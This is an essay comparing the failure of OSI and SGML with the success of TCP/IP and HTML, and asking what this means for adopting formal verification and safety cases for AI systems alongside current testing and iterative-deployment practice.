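# Why heavyweight formal standards lose to lightweight practice, and what that predicts for AI safety methods

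## What counts as a heavyweight standard, and what counts as losing?

Several times in computing, experts have built a thorough, detailed standard or method, and most of the field has adopted something simpler and less complete. In networking, the Internet protocols (TCP/IP) beat the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols, which international standards bodies had designed. HTML, the language of web pages, spread far beyond SGML, the elaborate document standard it grew out of. Most programmers never adopted formal specification and proof, which use mathematics to state what a program must do and show that it does. Many software teams dropped document-heavy development processes for "agile" ones, with shorter work cycles and less paperwork. Some people conclude from such cases that the rigorous option usually loses to the one that is easier to start using. If that rule holds, it is bad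 news for two rigorous approaches to AI safety, formal verification (machine-checked proof that a system meets its specification) and the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). AI companies already have a lighter practice of testing a model, releasing it and fixing what goes wrong.

Megginson (1999) gave a blunt early version of the rule in *Why informal specs usually win*, on a mailing list for developers of XML, a simplified descendant of SGML. Megginson argued that a specification many people can easily understand will generally do better than a more formal one that few can, even if the informal one has gaps and ambiguities. One example was a formal specification in the SGML family that perhaps 10 or 20 people had ever bothered to work out. In an objection that appears in *Why do we write standards?* (Megginson, 1999), Paul Prescod held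 that wherever systems truly have to work together, somebody should formally specify how. This is compatible with Megginson's rule, which is about the specifications people adopt rather than the ones they ought to write.

### What makes a standard heavy

Heavyweight standards and lightweight practices differ in how much work an adopter must do before getting any benefit. Adopters must specify a heavyweight standard or method fully and follow it strictly before it benefits them, which takes each of them a lot of work. A lightweight practice is a simpler, partial approach that one team can start at once and extend later.

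Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, made much the same distinction for network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. With some protocols, the benefit exceeds the cost from the first installation. With others, the early cost exceeds the early benefit, and the balance improves only as more people join. Both kinds can succeed eventually, but early adopters of the second kind take the risk that others won't follow. The worst case is a "flag day", when everybody has to switch at once. Thaler and Aboba concluded from their case studies that meeting a real need and allowing gradual adoption mattered most to initial success, while good technical design made little difference.

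A method can be heavyweight even when one team can use it alone. Jackson and Wing (1996) said in *Lightweight formal methods* that industry would have no reason to adopt formal methods until the benefits came immediately, without "further massive investment". They proposed formalising only the riskiest details and using automatic analysis that finds errors reliably, instead of attempting a full proof. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) still contrast the "all-or-nothing character" of traditional proof-centred methods with a gentler route, in which engineers first test code against a partial specification and attempt a proof later if they want more assurance.

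Weight in this sense is different from length or strictness. McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, studied 155 documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's standards. Experts had already labelled each one as widely deployed or not. Longer documents did somewhat better, and so did those with more requirement words, such as MUST and SHOULD, on each page. Documents that might need changes across the whole Internet did worse. (The sample is small and the authors accepted a loose significance threshold of 0.1, so these are hints.)

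TLS 1.3, which secures connections to websites, is both rigorous and easy to adopt. According to Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, it runs to 160 pages and went through 29 drafts, and researchers did formal verification on it along the way. It has 21 listed implementations and is in the major browsers. A browser maker could ship it without waiting for every website to change. Rigour can spread quite easily when somebody else has already done the work, so "rigour loses" is too crude a version of the rule.

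### Three jobs that standards and methods do

The rule also groups together standards and methods that serve different purposes. Some standards let separate systems work together, as network protocols and document formats do. Some methods are for building a system, and others are for showing that a system is safe. This division is coarse (a UK government-hosted report on the economics of standards lists eight purposes, including compatibility, quality, and health and safety), but it matters because different people benefit from each kind.

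Roberts and Ziosi (2025) write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that firms adopt interoperability standards with little prompting because compatible products reach more customers. These standards also have a network effect, since each user gains when others adopt the same one. Firms usually need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their reputation, before they adopt standards that reduce harm to outsiders. Cihon (2019) similarly argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that market forces would not be enough to spread standards for fundamental AI research and other activities not closely tied to sales.

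Methods for building systems fall in between. The builder gets some of the benefit through fewer defects or less rework, but Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that vendors have strong reasons to ship quickly, while users and society bear much of the risk.

OSI and SGML are interoperability standards, while formal specification and heavyweight software processes are building methods. Safety cases differ from all four of these losers because their only purpose is to show that a system is safe. Formal verification fits both of the last two categories, since a proof can guide the people building a system and also persuade an outsider that it is safe. An AI company can write a safety case whether or not its rivals do, so a network effect is unlikely to eliminate the method as it can eliminate a network protocol. But the company also gains less from writing one, unless somebody with power over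 it wants to read it.

### Four ways it can turn out

Disappearance is only one possible outcome for a heavyweight standard. The outcomes differ in who uses the standard, what they use it for, and whether anyone would use it if no rule or customer required it.

| Outcome | Who uses it? | For what? | And if nothing required it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | Hardly anyone in the intended group | A rival does the job instead | Almost nobody would |
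| Confined to a niche | A small group with unusual needs | The original purpose | Some would, where failure is very costly |
| Adopted in a lighter form | Much of the intended group | Part of the purpose, without the most demanding parts | Many would |
| Adopted in full | Most of the intended group | The whole purpose | Most would, or a lasting rule keeps them at it |

The question about purpose is meant to detect relabelling. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises, rubber-stamping a conclusion. If an industry were full of such documents, anyone who only counted them would think it had fully adopted safety cases. The question about requirements separates a method that people value from one they would abandon without a mandate (a rule by a government or large buyer that requires it).

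It is harder to decide when to judge that a standard has lost. Thaler and Aboba's signs of failure are that no mainstream product implements a protocol, nobody deploys it, or nobody uses it. All three are true on the day the designers finish, so they suggest waiting about five to ten years before judging. Even that can be too short. The IETF first standardised IPv6, the successor to the Internet's original addressing scheme, in 1995, and Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, describes the period up to 2009 as stagnation. An observer in 2008 could reasonably have called IPv6 displaced. A decade later, about 28 per cent of the thousand most popular websites supported it, although Guérin's statistical model gave a protocol with its features a 1.5 per cent chance of success. Safety cases for advanced AI have attracted serious interest only since 2024, so by this measure any verdict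 on them is early.

### The two rigorous approaches to AI safety

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its formal specification, a mathematical description of what the system must do. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of the proof. Testing tries a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof covers every case within the specification (and nothing outside it). Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say the core of the checker can be small and free of AI, so a proof can give real assurance about code that an AI wrote. Traditional formal verification is among the most heavyweight methods. To prove something about a C program, for instance, engineers first need a well-tested mathematical account of C itself.

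A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea dates from the British nuclear industry of the 1960s. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give it four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and a report from outside testers. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and a list of good practices followed does not count as an argument. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a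 finished system at release, whereas established practice starts the case at the beginning of development and maintains it until the system is retired. On their view, the safety cases that AI companies might adopt could already be lighter than the full version.

### What AI companies do now

These approaches would replace or join current practice, which starts with evaluations, or tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, specialists inside and outside the company try to get harmful output from a model before release, and the company summarises the findings in a public "system card". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises these exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. They therefore don't show whether a user could act on the content, or how much it adds to what a web search would find.

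Companies also protect a model in layers by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Developers have made these layers more robust, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Monitoring mainly detects and reports problems. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, its value depends on whether a warning reliably leads to action, such as reviewing the case, blocking access or reverting to an earlier version.

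The rest is find-and-fix, which means releasing a system, watching for failures and correcting them as they appear. AI companies tend to call this "iterative deployment", which Fortune (2025) describes as releasing systems, learning from how people use them and refining the safety measures. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to learning from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Most software engineers work in a similar loop of testing and debugging. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think that loop is good enough to make products people will buy, but not to secure them against determined attackers.

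OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. Staff were making limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. One company could take each of these steps immediately, without fully defining what "safe" means for such a model, and the evaluations improved only after the failures.

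Many companies also have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. These policies spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that their real-world effectiveness remains largely untested. A framework applies to all of a company's advanced models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. For Buhl and colleagues, the safety case must also explain why following the framework makes that system safe enough. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the lighter practice becoming stricter, as companies move from voluntary principles towards specific requirements in evaluation and deployment.

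The failures so far do not clearly call for heavier methods. Advocates of rigour have in mind cases like the OpenAI episode, where the tests missed a problem that nobody had thought to test for. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established methods, including red-teaming and monitoring, could probably have prevented some other recent incidents. For those, the easiest remedy would have been to apply these lightweight methods properly.

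### Famous cases and missing base rates

People remember OSI and SGML because the contests were dramatic and the losing standards were ambitious. They rarely talk about rigorous standards that worked or sloppy ones that failed. Hindsight makes this bias worse. If observers call a standard "heavyweight" because it lost, the claim that heavyweight standards lose is true by definition. That is a good reason to judge weight by how much adopters had to put in before they saw a benefit.

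Four cases are too few to give a base rate. The closest figure covers only Internet standards. Guérin reports that about 60 per cent of a random sample of 200 succeeded, meaning that their intended users widely adopted them. In *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption*, a related study of about 250 Internet standards documents, Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues (2017) note that many protocols have failed despite a sound design and a well-grounded purpose. In Guérin's account, the strongest predictors of failure were an established rival and incompatibility with an earlier version. Neither measures weight, so the 60 per cent figure is little help in judging how heavy standards fare against light ones.

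It also leaves out every proposal that died before publication. Huitema warns of this "survivor bias" in a similar exercise. He took a random sample of 20 documents from 2018 and rated three as highly deployed and six as moderately deployed, but considered the sample too small to support any ratio. Even this much data is missing for AI standards, since Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of who adopts which. We therefore cannot infer from the famous cases how often the heavier option loses. They can show what went wrong for it, and we can check whether the same things went wrong where a heavyweight method survived.

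## Why did the OSI network protocols lose to TCP/IP?

OSI lost to a rival that worked in much the same way. The National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985) judged TCP/IP and its closest OSI counterparts functionally equivalent, and recommended that the Defense Department move to OSI. The report compared only the protocols that carry data across networks, not the OSI designs for email or directories. Ten years later, the US government stopped requiring its agencies to buy OSI. If the core designs were that close, technical merit explains little of the result. The way the two groups wrote their protocols and got them to users probably explains more.

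### What OSI set out to do

Exchanging data between computers is a large job, so designers divide it into layers, each providing a service to the one above. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the US government's purchasing standard for OSI, defines a protocol as the rules for communication between a layer on one machine and the same layer on another. When someone sends an email, the mail program handles only the exchange with its counterpart at the other end. Lower layers find a route and put the bits on the wire, so engineers can replace copper with fibre without rewriting the mail program.

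OSI has seven layers. The table is based on *Open System Interconnection (OSI) 1975*, part of *History of Computer Communications*, James Pelkey's online history drawn from interviews.

| Layer | Name | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Application | Gives programs the network service they need, such as email or file transfer |
| 6 | Presentation | Converts between data formats |
| 5 | Session | Coordinates the exchange between two programs |
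| 4 | Transport | Makes sure data arrives intact from end to end |
| 3 | Network | Routes data |
| 2 | Data link | Moves a unit of data across one physical link |
| 1 | Physical | Sends bits over the wire |

In the 1970s IBM and the European telephone monopolies were planning networks that would protect their existing businesses. The historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), traces OSI to a 1977 British proposal for standards that would let computers from different makers work together. The British took it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where a subcommittee dismissed the subject as "not mature enough". According to History of Computer Communications, the parent committee overruled the subcommittee a week later, despite American opposition, and created a new one for OSI.

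Charles Bachman of Honeywell chaired the OSI group. He had won the Turing Award for work on databases but had no experience with communication protocols. In an interview from the Computer History Museum (2018), Bachman recalled using Honeywell's own network specifications to prepare the American proposal. The group first met in Washington in early 1978, and every country submitted a paper proposing layers. Hubert Zimmermann of the French delegation stayed late with a few others to cut and paste a document of about twelve pages, which already had the basic elements of the final model. Zimmermann said they chose the version with seven layers because "it was not worse than the others".

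This document became the OSI Reference Model, a framework that defined what each layer should do but was not software anyone could install. The protocols came later, layer by layer.

### Four stages and two designs

Each OSI standard had to pass through four stages. The Reference Model became a working draft in 1979, a draft proposal in November 1980 and a draft international standard in January 1982. ISO approved it as an international standard in May 1983, though it is dated 1984.

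According to History of Computer Communications' *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)*, a British delegate at the 1980 vote in Berlin condemned the draft's English and reported that British experts wanted to throw it away. This so annoyed the people who had worked on the draft that they united and passed it. The vote on the later draft was 22 to 2, with the United States and Germany against, but ISO still delayed publication while it tried to resolve the American objections. Five years is quite fast for an international committee, but it produced only the framework. Each layer then needed two more standards, one for the service it provided and one for the protocol.

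Delegates also disagreed about the basic question of whether to send data as datagrams or over virtual circuits. Datagrams are separate packets that each carry an address and travel independently. Some may arrive late or not at all, and the computers at either end have to handle that. With a virtual circuit, the network first sets up a connection, as in a telephone call, and the packets follow it. Computer scientists mostly wanted datagrams, while telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, which resembled the networks they already ran. In 1975 the telephone engineers' standards body, the CCITT, had rejected a datagram proposal from an international group that included Vint Cerf. Cerf was so discouraged that he left the group and went to work on networks for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

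OSI's designers needed the telephone companies' support, so they included both connections and datagrams. Early drafts of the Reference Model provided only for communication over a connection, even though the leading local networks used datagrams. European computer manufacturers proposed several classes of transport protocol as a compromise, and OSI ended up with five. Class 0 left most of the work to a telephone company's network, while class 4 (TP-4) did roughly what TCP did. History of Computer Communications reports that the Americans voted against the package in June 1982, partly because the classes were incompatible with each other. The model also needed an addendum to permit datagrams, and the addendum had to go through the approval stages too. ISO published it as *Information processing systems* (1987) in July 1987, more than four years after the model's approval.

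Compromise made OSI bigger without making it much more compatible. Two companies could both follow the standards and still build products that did not connect, because they had chosen different options. Governments and industry groups had to write further documents, called profiles, to specify which options to use. *Understanding OSI* says in its chapter *Organizational matters* that no document even listed all the standards that made up OSI.

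Dave Crocker managed the development of commercial products for both protocol families. In *OSI* (Crocker, 2013), a reply to Russell's article, he wrote that engineers on both sides arrived with long and differing lists of requirements. OSI's committees tried to satisfy every requirement, while the Internet's engineers looked for the ones the lists shared. That gave the Internet's engineers a small, useful subset to release early and extend with experience, though the omissions, including security, caused problems later.

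### Free code and a deadline

ARPA had fewer people to satisfy. Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design for TCP in 1974, and the Defense Department made TCP and IP its standards in 1978. History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense* lists the contracts under which the department then paid the engineering firm BBN and several universities to write TCP/IP for Unix and for IBM's operating systems. The University of California, Berkeley, included TCP/IP in its widely used version of Unix, so a computer science department could get networking with its operating system.

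ARPA also forced people to switch, so TCP/IP did not spread purely by voluntary choice. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, the ARPANET, and contractors who wanted to stay connected had to adopt TCP/IP. This was a flag day, when everyone has to switch at once, which Thaler and Aboba consider the worst case for adoption. It worked because ARPA paid for both the network and much of the research done on it, and because the replacement software already existed.

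The IETF took over the day-to-day engineering in 1986. Its first meeting had 21 people, and a typical meeting in 1988 had about a hundred. David Clark, a leading Internet engineer, famously stated its working rule in a 1992 speech, rejecting "kings, presidents, and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Russell used the phrase in the title of an earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006). Rough consensus means strongly dominant agreement, which lets a group go ahead over the objections of a few. Running code means that engineers build a working version while they are still writing the specification, so they discover which parts don't work.

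Clark gave the speech during a fight over OSI. The Internet was heading for a shortage of addresses, and some of its leaders favoured replacing IP with an OSI protocol called CLNP. Russell says the engineers rebelled because they considered this heresy. Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance in the evaluation then under way, and that people were angry with the leadership for choosing before the evaluation finished. Either way, TCP/IP was already far ahead by 1992, so the slogan is better evidence of how Internet engineers worked (or liked to think they worked) than of why they won.

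### Why the mandate did not create use

OSI had strong backing in the 1980s. The National Research Council committee recommended it despite knowing that the ARPANET had been running entirely on TCP for two years and that no large operational system used TP-4, OSI's transport protocol. The committee expected the rest of the world to adopt OSI, and it estimated that buying standard commercial products would save the Defense Department between 30 and 80 per cent. A minority wanted a demonstration first, lasting at most eighteen months. The report warned that if the move took several more years, the department's networks would be virtually all TCP by the late 1980s and expensive to convert.

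The Defense Department accepted the advice but could not act on it immediately because nobody was selling the protocols yet. In 1988 the Commerce Department published GOSIP, a profile of OSI for government purchases. GOSIP became compulsory on 15 August 1990, and by then Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany had profiles too. Lawrence Landweber, an Internet pioneer who served on the 1985 committee, recalls in *Untold Internet* (Landweber 2015) that most European governments and the European Commission would not fund Internet research and development.

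An agency could comply with GOSIP by buying OSI software and still run TCP/IP, although people often describe the rule as an order to use OSI. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), published the month the rule took effect, clarified that it applied to new networks and major upgrades, not existing equipment. Agencies had to buy OSI only where it could do the job, and they could buy other protocols for the same network. The head of an agency could grant a waiver if compliance would harm its mission or cost too much. NIST, the standards agency that issued GOSIP, was not responsible for enforcing it.

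There was also little OSI to run. Several parts, including directory services and network management, were still unfinished in 1990. The Corporation for Open Systems, which existed to test and promote OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its own internal network in 1987. It had bought computers from Sun, which did not yet support OSI, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. A researcher at the corporation admitted that "it may look bad". ISO itself was one of Crocker's TCP/IP customers, and its IT manager told him that nothing else would meet the operational requirement. When Crocker's company asked customers what help they would need in moving from TCP to OSI, they said they needed help moving from OSI to TCP.

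In 1993 the government convened a panel to reconsider its choice of OSI. Scott Bradner, an IETF insider, explained in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that five years after the government had officially chosen OSI, the use of other protocols, especially TCP/IP, was still expanding. The panel proposed making OSI optional. Slides by Milo Medin of NASA, a panel member, show that American organisations supported the draft by two to one, while comments from abroad were three to one against it. OSI became optional in May 1995 under NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), which also accepted the IETF's standards for government purchases.

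The US government issued two mandates, and only the first worked. ARPA required sites on its network to use TCP/IP by 1983 or lose their connection, and the software was ready. GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI products, but these were often unavailable, and the mandate had generous exceptions and no enforcement. It is hard to say whether a stricter GOSIP would have saved OSI. Enforcing it in 1990 would have meant cutting agencies off from networks that worked.

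### Which explanation holds up?

Russell argues that openness slowed OSI down. Under ISO's rules, any interested party could take part, including companies that would lose money if OSI succeeded. John Day, an OSI delegate, said IBM's representatives played rival delegations "like a violin". Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, and some complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Bachman had worried about this in 1978, asking whether anyone could imagine ten computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten countries agreeing on anything in the foreseeable future.

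In his later book, Russell adds that the Internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. Participants were still arguing about this in April 2026 on a mailing list for Internet history, under the title *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*. Dave Crocker replied that central funding did not mean central decisions, since the work still required agreement among very independent people (D. Crocker, 2026). Steve Crocker, who helped start the ARPANET's technical notes, thought the single source of money mattered less than the fact that "our primary customer for this work was ourselves" (S. Crocker, 2026). Because the designers used the network themselves, they could quickly find out when it didn't work.

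*A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Day, 2026) defends the ISO process as representative democracy, which is deliberately slow. Formal votes sometimes helped Day get around IBM's stonewalling. Day thinks the fatal choice was to collaborate with the telephone companies' CCITT, whose aims were incompatible with the computer scientists', but doubts that Europeans had any alternative while the telephone monopolies controlled the lines. This explanation is more specific than "committees are slow", and it fits the history of the five transport classes fairly well.

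Noel Chiappa, another early Internet engineer, found Russell's history pretty accurate but thought it overstated the importance of the standards process. He wrote that the average user didn't care whether the transport classes duplicated each other (Chiappa 2013, in *OSI*). Users wanted to communicate, and more people were already on the Internet, so the network effect favoured TCP/IP. A marketing manager at one network company estimated in 1987 that TCP/IP had five or six times as many customers and vendors as OSI.

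I think Chiappa's explanation, which rests on the Internet's long head start, depends on Russell's, because if OSI had moved faster, it would have competed with a much smaller Internet.

The Internet was still small in 1983, and OSI's delays gave it several years to grow. But a head start alone was not enough. IBM launched a network architecture in 1974, but designed it to connect terminals to a central computer, and it did not become the common way to link different makers' machines.

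The price of the documents probably mattered least. ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time, while the Internet standards were free, but any firm able to build networking products could afford ISO's. Free documents did bring in more reviewers, and Dave Crocker remembers meeting a stranger in northern Borneo who had read them. Free software made a bigger difference. Marc Levilion of IBM France told Russell that with TCP/IP "you just have to load it", whereas OSI was more complete and elaborate, but expensive.

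Public subsidy helped TCP/IP, but governments spent heavily on OSI too. Landweber says that countries outside the United States wasted billions of dollars on it, though he gives no breakdown and was hardly neutral. The US standards agency built OSI test systems and a gateway between the two protocol families. But ARPA paid for software that people could use immediately, while OSI's sponsors paid largely for specifications, tests and demonstrations.

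These causes reinforced one another, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. But the order of events suggests that OSI's main handicap was how much had to be finished before anyone benefited. An OSI buyer needed completed standards, an agreed set of options, products that followed them, and other people who had bought such products, while a TCP/IP user in 1985 needed only a copy of the software and a connection.

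### The parts that survived

The seven OSI layers remain a standard way to teach networking, and three working parts of OSI are still in daily use, having outlasted the rest.

X.509 is a format for digital certificates, which tie a name to a cryptographic key. It was published in 1988 as part of X.500, a set of standards for a worldwide electronic directory. The directory was never built, but the certificates were useful without it. In secure web connections today, a website sends its X.509 certificate directly to the browser, which checks the signature against its own list of trusted authorities.

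LDAP, the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol, began as a simpler way to use an X.500 directory. The original access protocol required the user's machine to run a full set of OSI layers. In 1993 engineers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere published LDAP, which ran over TCP. At first it passed requests on to an X.500 server. Later, developers built directories that used LDAP alone, and many organisations now use it to look up staff accounts.

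Routers within a network use the IS-IS routing protocol to exchange information about which links are working, and each then calculates the best paths. The proceedings of the IETF (1990) list a talk on using IS-IS for IP networks and for networks that ran both IP and OSI protocols. Many large Internet providers still use it, and a provider can run it inside its own network without asking its neighbours to change anything.

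All three could work without the other OSI layers, and an organisation could start using them without waiting for the whole Internet to switch. CLNP could not replace IP this way, because computers everywhere would have had to support it. OSI's email standard, X.400, was awkward because its addresses had to name the company that carried the mail. Dave Crocker recalls business cards with several very long addresses for the same person, identical except for the carrier.

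## Why did SGML give way to HTML?

ISO, the body behind OSI, also published the Standard Generalized Markup Language (SGML), in 1986. Unlike TCP/IP, which competed with OSI, HTML copied SGML's notation and for years was officially a form of SGML. But browsers never enforced SGML's rules. After several attempts to make web authors follow strict rules failed, browser makers wrote an extremely detailed standard for displaying pages that break them.

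### How SGML works

Markup means labels that an author adds to a text to show what its parts are:

```
<recipe>
<title>Pancakes</title>
<step>Beat two eggs into the flour.</step>
<step>Fry in a hot pan.</step>
</recipe>
```

In SGML, a start tag such as `<title>` and its end tag, `</title>`, enclose an element. The tags show what the element is and leave its appearance to the program that processes the file. ISO's *Standard Generalized Markup Language (SGML)* (1986) explains that earlier systems put formatting commands in the text, so using a file on another system or for another purpose could mean changing all the markup. With descriptive tags, one program can print a recipe while another collects recipe titles for an index.

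SGML has no recipe tag, or any other tag of its own. It is a language for defining sets of tags. Whoever designs a type of document writes a document type definition (DTD), which is a formal grammar for it. A DTD for recipes needs only two lines:

```
<!ELEMENT recipe       - - (title, step+)>
<!ELEMENT (title|step) - O (#PCDATA)>
```

The first line requires a recipe to contain one title followed by at least one step, and the second allows only text inside a title or a step. A validator, a program that checks documents against the DTD, would reject a recipe with the title at the end. SGML required every document to have a DTD and conform to it, as Microsoft's *XML and Draconian Error Handling* notes.

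The letter O in the second line belongs to OMITTAG, an optional SGML feature that lets authors leave out the end tag. If a second `<step>` appears while the first is still open, the parser (the program that works out a document's structure) has to infer that the first has ended, because the DTD doesn't allow one step inside another. The parser therefore has to read the DTD before it can parse the document. Another feature, SHORTTAG, lets an author write `<title/Pancakes/` for the whole title element. SHORTREF lets ordinary typing stand for markup, so that a blank line can start a new paragraph, and CONCUR lets one document have several overlapping structures. Users can also replace the angle brackets with other characters.

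These features made some sense in 1986, when people typed tags by hand and ISO wanted SGML to work on the millions of keyboards and terminals already in use. But they made parsers harder to write. The standard is 155 pages long and warns that it "may prove difficult reading" for people who know documents rather than compilers. Developers almost never implemented some of the features, according to the conference abstract *Extensible Markup Language (XML)*, and users had to learn several other languages to write DTDs and control layout.

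Large organisations with long-lived documents were willing to make this effort. *Some SGML history* lists the US tax service, the US Defense Department and the European Union's publications office among the early adopters. Humanities scholars wanted texts they could share and reuse without depending on one company's software, as Vanhoutte (2004) describes in *SGML*. An organisation with thousands of similar manuals could write one DTD and use it for all of them, so it had much more to gain than somebody with a single page to publish.

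### SGML's look without its grammar

*Introduction*, the first chapter of an online book on HTML parsing by an editor of the HTML standard, explains that browsers never used an SGML parser. HTML drew on an existing set of SGML tags, and later versions had a proper DTD, but browsers ignored it and used a rough, built-in version of HTML's grammar. An author could type a few tags, open the file in a browser and see a web page.

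Validators and browsers therefore disagreed in both directions. A validator would accept `<title/Pancakes/`, while a browser would treat it as the beginning of an unfinished tag. The opposite case was far more common:

```
<p>Do <b>not <i>touch</b> this</i> wire.</p>
```

Here `p` marks a paragraph, `b` bold and `i` italic. The author closed the bold element before the italic element inside it, so the two overlap instead of nesting. A validator reports an error at `</b>`. A browser still shows the sentence, with "not" in bold, "touch" in bold italic and "this" in italic, which is presumably what the author wanted.

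Every browser maker had a reason to accept such pages. O'Callahan (2008), who worked at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, argued in *Status* that if two browsers are otherwise equal, users and authors will prefer the one that makes sense of pages the other rejects. Authors also had little reason to correct their mistakes, because they tested pages in a browser and not against the specification. Van Kesteren (2006) pointed out in *On error handling* that rival companies then had to reverse engineer how the market leader's browser recovered from errors.

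Their copies were imperfect. *Introduction* reproduces a comparison by Ian Hickson, then the HTML standard's editor, of how browsers handled another pair of overlapping tags. Internet Explorer put one piece of text inside two separate elements at once, which could send a script into an endless loop. Firefox built different structures depending partly on where the network split the page into packets. A page could look fine in each browser while its script worked in only one.

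### Attempts to restore strictness

In 1996 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which then set the Web's standards, started work on a cut-down SGML called XML. The first draft, W3C (1996), listed three goals: compatibility with SGML, programs that were easy to write, and as few optional features as possible, "ideally zero". XML 1.0 became a W3C recommendation in February 1998. It has two levels of correctness. A document is well-formed if its elements nest properly, every element is closed or marked as empty, and attribute values are in quotation marks. It is valid if it also follows a DTD. A program can check that a document is well-formed without a DTD, so XML took much less work to adopt than SGML.

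XML was stricter than SGML about errors, though. Tim Bray, one of its designers, wanted a parser to stop passing on a document's content at the first well-formedness error. Bray (1997) wrote that HTML had no rules for errors, so companies had to handle "any and all collections of bytes" that an early Netscape browser had accepted. In a follow-up message, *Error handling* (Bray, 1997), he argued that programs should not guess when reading XML because it would carry financial transactions, whereas a botched web page is merely unfortunate. Authors who cared only about appearance could keep using HTML. He also conceded that forgiving browsers were perhaps an important part of the Web's success.

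The working group adopted the strict rule by seven votes to four in May 1997, according to W3C's *DraconianErrorHandling*. James Clark, the group's technical lead, thought users should choose what to do with bad data and planned to keep offering that choice even if the specification forbade it. Netscape and Microsoft supported the strict rule. Bray confirmed in *Word and XML* (1999) that "both the big boys asked for it", although he thought the group would have adopted it anyway. Each company gained by being more forgiving than the other, and both were tired of competing this way. A common rule could end that competition only if both companies followed it. Willison (2008) quoted a critic who called this an unstable equilibrium that lasts until one player defects.

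The W3C tried to bring the rule to web pages with XHTML 1.0, a rewrite of HTML as XML published in 2000. One misplaced tag was supposed to replace the whole page with an error message. This rarely happened, because browsers choose a parser by the label the server attaches to each file. Most authors sent XHTML with the ordinary HTML label, so browsers used their forgiving HTML parsers. Internet Explorer didn't support the XML label anyway. Lawson, a web developer, called XML on the Web "all risk and no advantage", since browsers that supported it did nothing special with it.

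David Baron of Mozilla didn't think browser makers could have imposed strictness on HTML itself. Baron (2007) argued that people would start writing pages in a new version of HTML before any browser enforced its rules. The first browser to enforce them would then appear to break pages that had worked the day before, and its users would leave. A strict rule has to be in place before any program accepts the format, and by 2007 it was well over a decade too late to do that for HTML.

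The W3C went further with XHTML 2, which was not backwards compatible with existing pages. At a workshop in June 2004, some participants proposed extending HTML instead, but lost the vote 14 to 8, according to STC, an association of technical writers. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to extend HTML themselves. Five years later, W3C's *XHTML 2 Working Group Expected to Stop Work End of 2009* announced that the consortium would let the XHTML 2 group's charter lapse and put more resources into HTML5, which had grown out of WHATWG's work. Pemberton (2009), in *XHTML2*, insisted that the project wasn't dead and would continue elsewhere, but browsers never adopted it.

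### An exact standard for broken pages

WHATWG took errors seriously in a different way, by defining how browsers should handle them. Its parsing rules, which Hickson finished a first draft of in February 2006, tell a browser exactly what structure to build from any sequence of characters, correct or not.

WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the current version, divides the work into two stages. The first reads the characters and splits them into tags and text, moving among 84 defined states, such as "tag name state", with a rule in each state for every character that could come next. The second stage builds the tree of elements, using 21 modes for different parts of a page. In the sentence about the wire, the parser reaches `</b>` and closes both the bold element and the italic one inside it, but keeps a note that italic is still in force. When the next text arrives, it opens a new italic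 element. The result is the same as if the author had written:

```
<p>Do <b>not <i>touch</i></b><i> this</i> wire.</p>
```

The misplaced tag is still an error, and a program that checks authors' pages has to report it, but browsers have an agreed way to continue processing the page.

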